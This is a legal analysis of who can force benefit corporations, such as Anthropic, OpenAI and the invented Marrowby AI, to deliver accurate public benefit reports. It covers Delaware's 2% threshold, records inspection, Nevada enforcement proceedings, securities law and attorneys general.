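Delaware and Nevada leave enforcement almost entirely to a company's own stockholders and directors. The people a benefit corporation promises to help can't sue for a report, and neither state's benefit corporation law makes an official responsible for requesting one. Companies listed on a stock exchange must also follow securities law. Because a charity controls OpenAI, two attorneys general also have a say there.

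How hard it is to force a company to report depends largely on how the company has failed. Imagine that Marrowby AI, an invented maker of a medical assistant, is a Delaware company that owes its stockholders a statement by the end of 2027. It could send nothing, send a letter about rural health that leaves out the board's standards and the results, or send a complete statement that claims 310 clinics when it has 210. The missing statement would be the easiest failure to prove. Proving that a statement is false may require access to the company's own records.

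| Who | No report | Required contents missing | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware stockholders | Can probably sue, however few shares they own | Can probably sue, but may need a large holding | Can sue if directors knowingly misled them |
| Nevada shareholders with 2% of a class | Can sue | Can probably sue | Can probably sue |
| Directors | Can sue in Nevada; can inspect records in Delaware | Same | Same |
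| Attorneys general | Need a separate power, as over OpenAI | Same | Could try consumer or charity law |
| Securities regulators | No direct power | No direct power | Can act if it misleads investors |
| The public | Can't sue | Can't sue | Can't sue under benefit corporation law |

### Delaware's ownership threshold

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%. The rule covers every type of suit, including derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

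At a listed company worth $50 million, 2% is only $1 million, so the dollar figure doesn't matter. Above $100 million, it matters more as the company's value rises. The Anthropic rows below use the valuations from its May funding round and its November offering, both given in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

| Company | Calculation | Smallest holding that can sue over the balance |
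|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before its listing | 2% of $965 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic after its listing | The lesser of $30 billion (2% of $1.5 trillion) and $2 million | $2 million, or 24,097 shares at $83 |
| OpenAI Group, still private | 2% of its reported $852 billion value | About $17 billion |

The 2% figures are approximate because a valuation can include shares that employees have yet to acquire, while section 367 counts only outstanding shares. The listing still cut the threshold almost 10,000-fold. Twenty-five people with $80,000 of stock each can now bring a suit that only the founders or a few very large investors could have brought in May.

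Section 367 preserves the other conditions for derivative suits, including section 327's requirement that plaintiffs owned stock at the time of the conduct they complain about. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November can't bring a derivative suit over a decision the board made in September.

The threshold is also measured in shares rather than votes. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the shares held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were few and had very little financial value. The trustees are there to guard the balance, but those shares almost certainly don't entitle them to sue over it. They would have to rely on their power to replace directors.

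### Does the threshold cover a missing statement?

Section 367's minimum shareholding for bringing a suit probably doesn't apply to suits over a missing statement. The section refers only to the balancing requirement in section 365(a), and the duty to give stockholders a statement is in section 366. The earlier version, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), was also limited to section 365(a), and the legislature did not add section 366 when it rewrote the provision in 2020 to cover every type of suit. On this reading, someone with a single share of Anthropic could sue over a missing statement.

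Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), a guide for lawyers, describes the threshold more broadly, as a condition for bringing "a claim". This wording is probably shorthand, since the guide cites section 367 for it and immediately discusses suits for failure to balance.

A better objection is that section 366 doesn't name a remedy, while other sections of the statute expressly let a stockholder go to the Court of Chancery if a company refuses to show its records or its list of stockholders. A company could therefore argue that the legislature never meant stockholders to enforce section 366 in court. But then nobody could enforce the requirement to provide the statement, and a judge would probably be reluctant to accept that.

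Suits about a report's contents are harder. A letter without the board's standards plainly lacks something section 366 requires. But suppose a Marrowby stockholder complains that the standards are bad because they leave out wrong diagnoses. Marrowby could answer that this is a dispute about how the board balances competing interests. If a court agreed, both the 2% rule and the lenient test for directors' decisions in section 365(b) would apply.

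Stockholders have an older remedy for false statements, which doesn't depend on PBC law. In *Malone v. Brincat*, a 1998 case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information can breach their duties even when they aren't asking for a vote. An honest mistake about the number of clinics wouldn't be enough.

Searches on December 6, 2026 found no case in which a court had ordered a company to produce a benefit report or stockholder statement, or had ruled on the contents of one. Some disputes may have ended in a settlement or a private letter, which would leave no ruling to find.

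The nearest case is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026), which concerns balancing. Two lenders had gained control of MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, through a financing deal. Current and former stockholders sued the committee of directors that had evaluated the deal, and accused the lenders of helping the committee breach its duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery examines fiduciary duties* (2026), no one disputed the committee's independence. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case because the stockholders hadn't alleged facts that could overcome section 365(b).

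In an ordinary sale of control, Delaware judges may ask whether the directors sought the best price, a test called the *Revlon* standard. Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026) interprets Cook's decision to mean that this standard doesn't apply to PBCs, because their directors have to weigh more than price. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* describes the decision as the court's first on the form, which had existed for 13 years.

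The ruling suggests that suits over balancing will be difficult even for stockholders who own enough shares. It should matter less in a suit over a missing statement, because section 365(b) protects decisions that involve balancing, and section 366 doesn't let the board decide whether to send a statement.

### Getting hold of past statements

A stockholder who doesn't know whether a statement exists can ask to inspect the company's records, which is cheaper than suing over the statement. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any stockholder inspect certain records, however few shares they own. The stockholder must make a written demand under oath, describe the records and the purpose with reasonable precision, and have a purpose that relates to their interest as a stockholder. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery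 to order the inspection.

The legislature narrowed this right in March 2025. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that stockholders' demands had been growing and that some judges had ordered inspections almost as broad as pretrial discovery. Section 220 now has a fixed list of records, which includes everything the company has sent to stockholders generally in the past three years. That should cover stockholder statements.

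The statements are due at least every two years, so a three-year window should contain at least one. A demand to Anthropic in December 2026 would cover statements sent since December 2023. It should produce a statement sent in 2025, if there was one, but probably not one sent in 2023.

The list is less helpful to a stockholder if the company never sent a statement. A court can order a substitute when a company has no board minutes or annual financial statements, but not when it has no communications to stockholders. The stockholder would have to search the board's minutes and papers, which are not subject to the three-year limit, for signs that the directors had set objectives or approved a statement. To get anything outside the list, the stockholder must show a compelling need for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

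Board papers are also a good place to look for evidence that a figure is false. If Marrowby's directors had received a count of 210 clinics before they approved a statement claiming 310, the papers should include the lower count. If the true count never reached the board, it might be only in operating data, which isn't on the list.

Any stockholder can also ask for the current bylaws, which might contain a promise to publish the statements.

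The company can impose reasonable limits on how a stockholder uses the information they obtain. A reporter who bought one share of Anthropic might therefore be allowed to read an old statement but not publish it. Anthropic could also object that writing an article isn't a stockholder's purpose. Finding out whether the company has complied with section 366 is a stronger reason for asking to see the statement, though a court could still reject it.

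Delaware directors have a broader right to inspect company records. They can look beyond the fixed list for any purpose reasonably related to their job, and a company that objects must prove that the purpose is improper. A single director at Marrowby who doubted the reported number of clinics could probably find the real number, but would need a majority of the board to correct the statement.

Anthropic's trustees can find out whether a statement exists because they hold stock, and section 366 entitles stockholders to receive it. They can also request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, under an agreement that Morley and colleagues described in 2023. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding plainly excessive expense, but neither would justify withholding a document that the law requires it to give stockholders.

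### Nevada's benefit enforcement proceeding

Nevada's law is clearer. The Nevada Legislature created a special type of suit, the benefit enforcement proceeding, that expressly covers a company's failure to deliver its benefit report or to post it online. Only the following can bring one:

- the company itself;
- a shareholder who owned at least 2% of a class or series of shares at the time of the failure;
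- any director;
- a person or group that owned at least 5% of the company's parent at that time;
- anyone else whom the company's articles or bylaws authorize.

Nevada's 2% test is often easier to meet than Delaware's because it applies to a single class or series. Suppose Marrowby has 100 million shares, including a series of 1 million preferred shares. An investor with 20,000 of the preferred shares could sue in Nevada over a missing report. The same investor would need 2 million shares to sue in Delaware over the balancing duty while Marrowby was private. But Nevada has no $2 million alternative for listed companies, so a small investor in a very large listed company would find Delaware's test easier to meet.

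A report without the required contents probably counts as a failure to deliver one, because the law calls for a report "as required by" the section that lists those contents. The definition of the proceeding doesn't mention false reports, so a shareholder challenging one would have to argue that it isn't the report the law requires, or that the directors broke their duty to give an honest opinion on whether the company had failed to pursue its public benefit.

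Chapter 78B doesn't list the orders a judge can make. The obvious order is one requiring the company to deliver or post the report. The company doesn't owe damages for failing to create a public benefit, but if it broke the rules without justification, the judge may make it pay the plaintiff's reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees. A shareholder who wins can therefore expect to get the report and perhaps have their expenses reimbursed, which is a weak incentive to sue.

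A company might also avoid a proceeding by giving up its benefit corporation status. Chapter 78B defines a benefit corporation as one that hasn't ended that status, so a former one such as xAI could argue that it is too late to start a proceeding over an old report.

California law, as published on FindLaw, lets any shareholder bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, regardless of how many shares they hold. This could matter for companies like Goodfire that don't publicly name their state of incorporation.

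### What changes when a company lists its shares

Once a company sells shares to the public, a false claim about its public benefit can cost it a lot of money. Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act, buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, and the company is liable even for an innocent error. Most other public statements fall mainly under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the speaker knew the truth or was reckless about it. Investors who sue under it must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result, but the SEC doesn't have to. Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so it already applies to what OpenAI tells its investors.

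None of this requires a benefit report. If Anthropic sent its stockholders no statement in 2027, the SEC would have a case only if the omission made any of the company's other statements to investors misleading.

A false claim must also be specific and important to a reasonable investor. Daniela Amodei's phrase "significant progress" in the Public Benefit Report is probably too vague. Her figure of 33,000 serious security flaws is specific, and customers might choose Claude because of it, so a gross exaggeration could affect the share price. A false claim about a few clinics would be just as dishonest, but it probably wouldn't affect the share price of a $1.5 trillion company.

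Claims about governance may carry more risk. On the first page of its S-1, Anthropic says the Trust "generally" elects a majority of the board. A buyer who relied on that page might feel misled on learning that one of those directors needs a committee's consent. In its defense, Anthropic could point to the word "generally" and to the governance sections, which it refers buyers to on the same page.

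Securities law compensates investors, so the disclosures it produces focus on what matters to them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That would fill a gap, because a prospectus doesn't have to include a harm to the public unless it is also important to investors.

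### What changes when a charity is in control

The attorney general has no stated role in enforcing reports under Delaware's PBC law or Nevada's chapter 78B. An attorney general who thought a report had deceived the public could try using consumer protection law, but that would be little help against a company that had published nothing.

OpenAI is in a different position because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. California's attorney general can demand documents and testimony to find out whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, under section 12588 of the state's Government Code. OpenAI also promised California and Delaware a yearly public report as part of its restructuring agreements. If the report doesn't appear, either state's attorney general could ask OpenAI for it and, if that failed, ask a court to enforce the promise.

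The attorneys general would find it much harder to object to a report with little detail, because OpenAI promised only to demonstrate progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain has listed eight topics it wants the report to cover, including whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and whether its rights would survive a share offering. OpenAI didn't promise to address any of them in the report, though the attorneys general could ask about them in private. They could challenge a false report more easily than most stockholders could, because they can demand evidence without owning shares.

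An attorney general could also press the Foundation to use its rights as a stockholder on the public's behalf. The Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, well above the 2% that section 367 requires, and it can inspect the company's records like any other stockholder. It might be reluctant to do so, because most of its directors would be investigating themselves.

Anthropic has no such charity above it. The Trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the Trust agreement. They didn't mention any public official who could enforce it.

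### What is left for the public

Members of the public can't sue a Nevada company for failing to post its benefit report on its website, even though the posting rule exists so that they can read the report.

Weak enforcement may be one reason companies ignore reporting rules. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, used hand-collected data on early benefit corporations and found that fewer than 10% had complied with their reporting duties. Murray also criticized most states' laws for vague requirements and a lack of effective enforcement. The figure is more than a decade old, and a large AI developer attracts far more attention than most of those companies did, but xAI did not release a public report despite that attention.

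A company can give outsiders more power. Under Nevada law, Marrowby's articles could authorize an association of rural clinics to bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, and the association could then sue for a missing report without owning a share. In Delaware, Marrowby's charter could require the company to publish its report, but the clinics would probably still depend on a stockholder to enforce that requirement.
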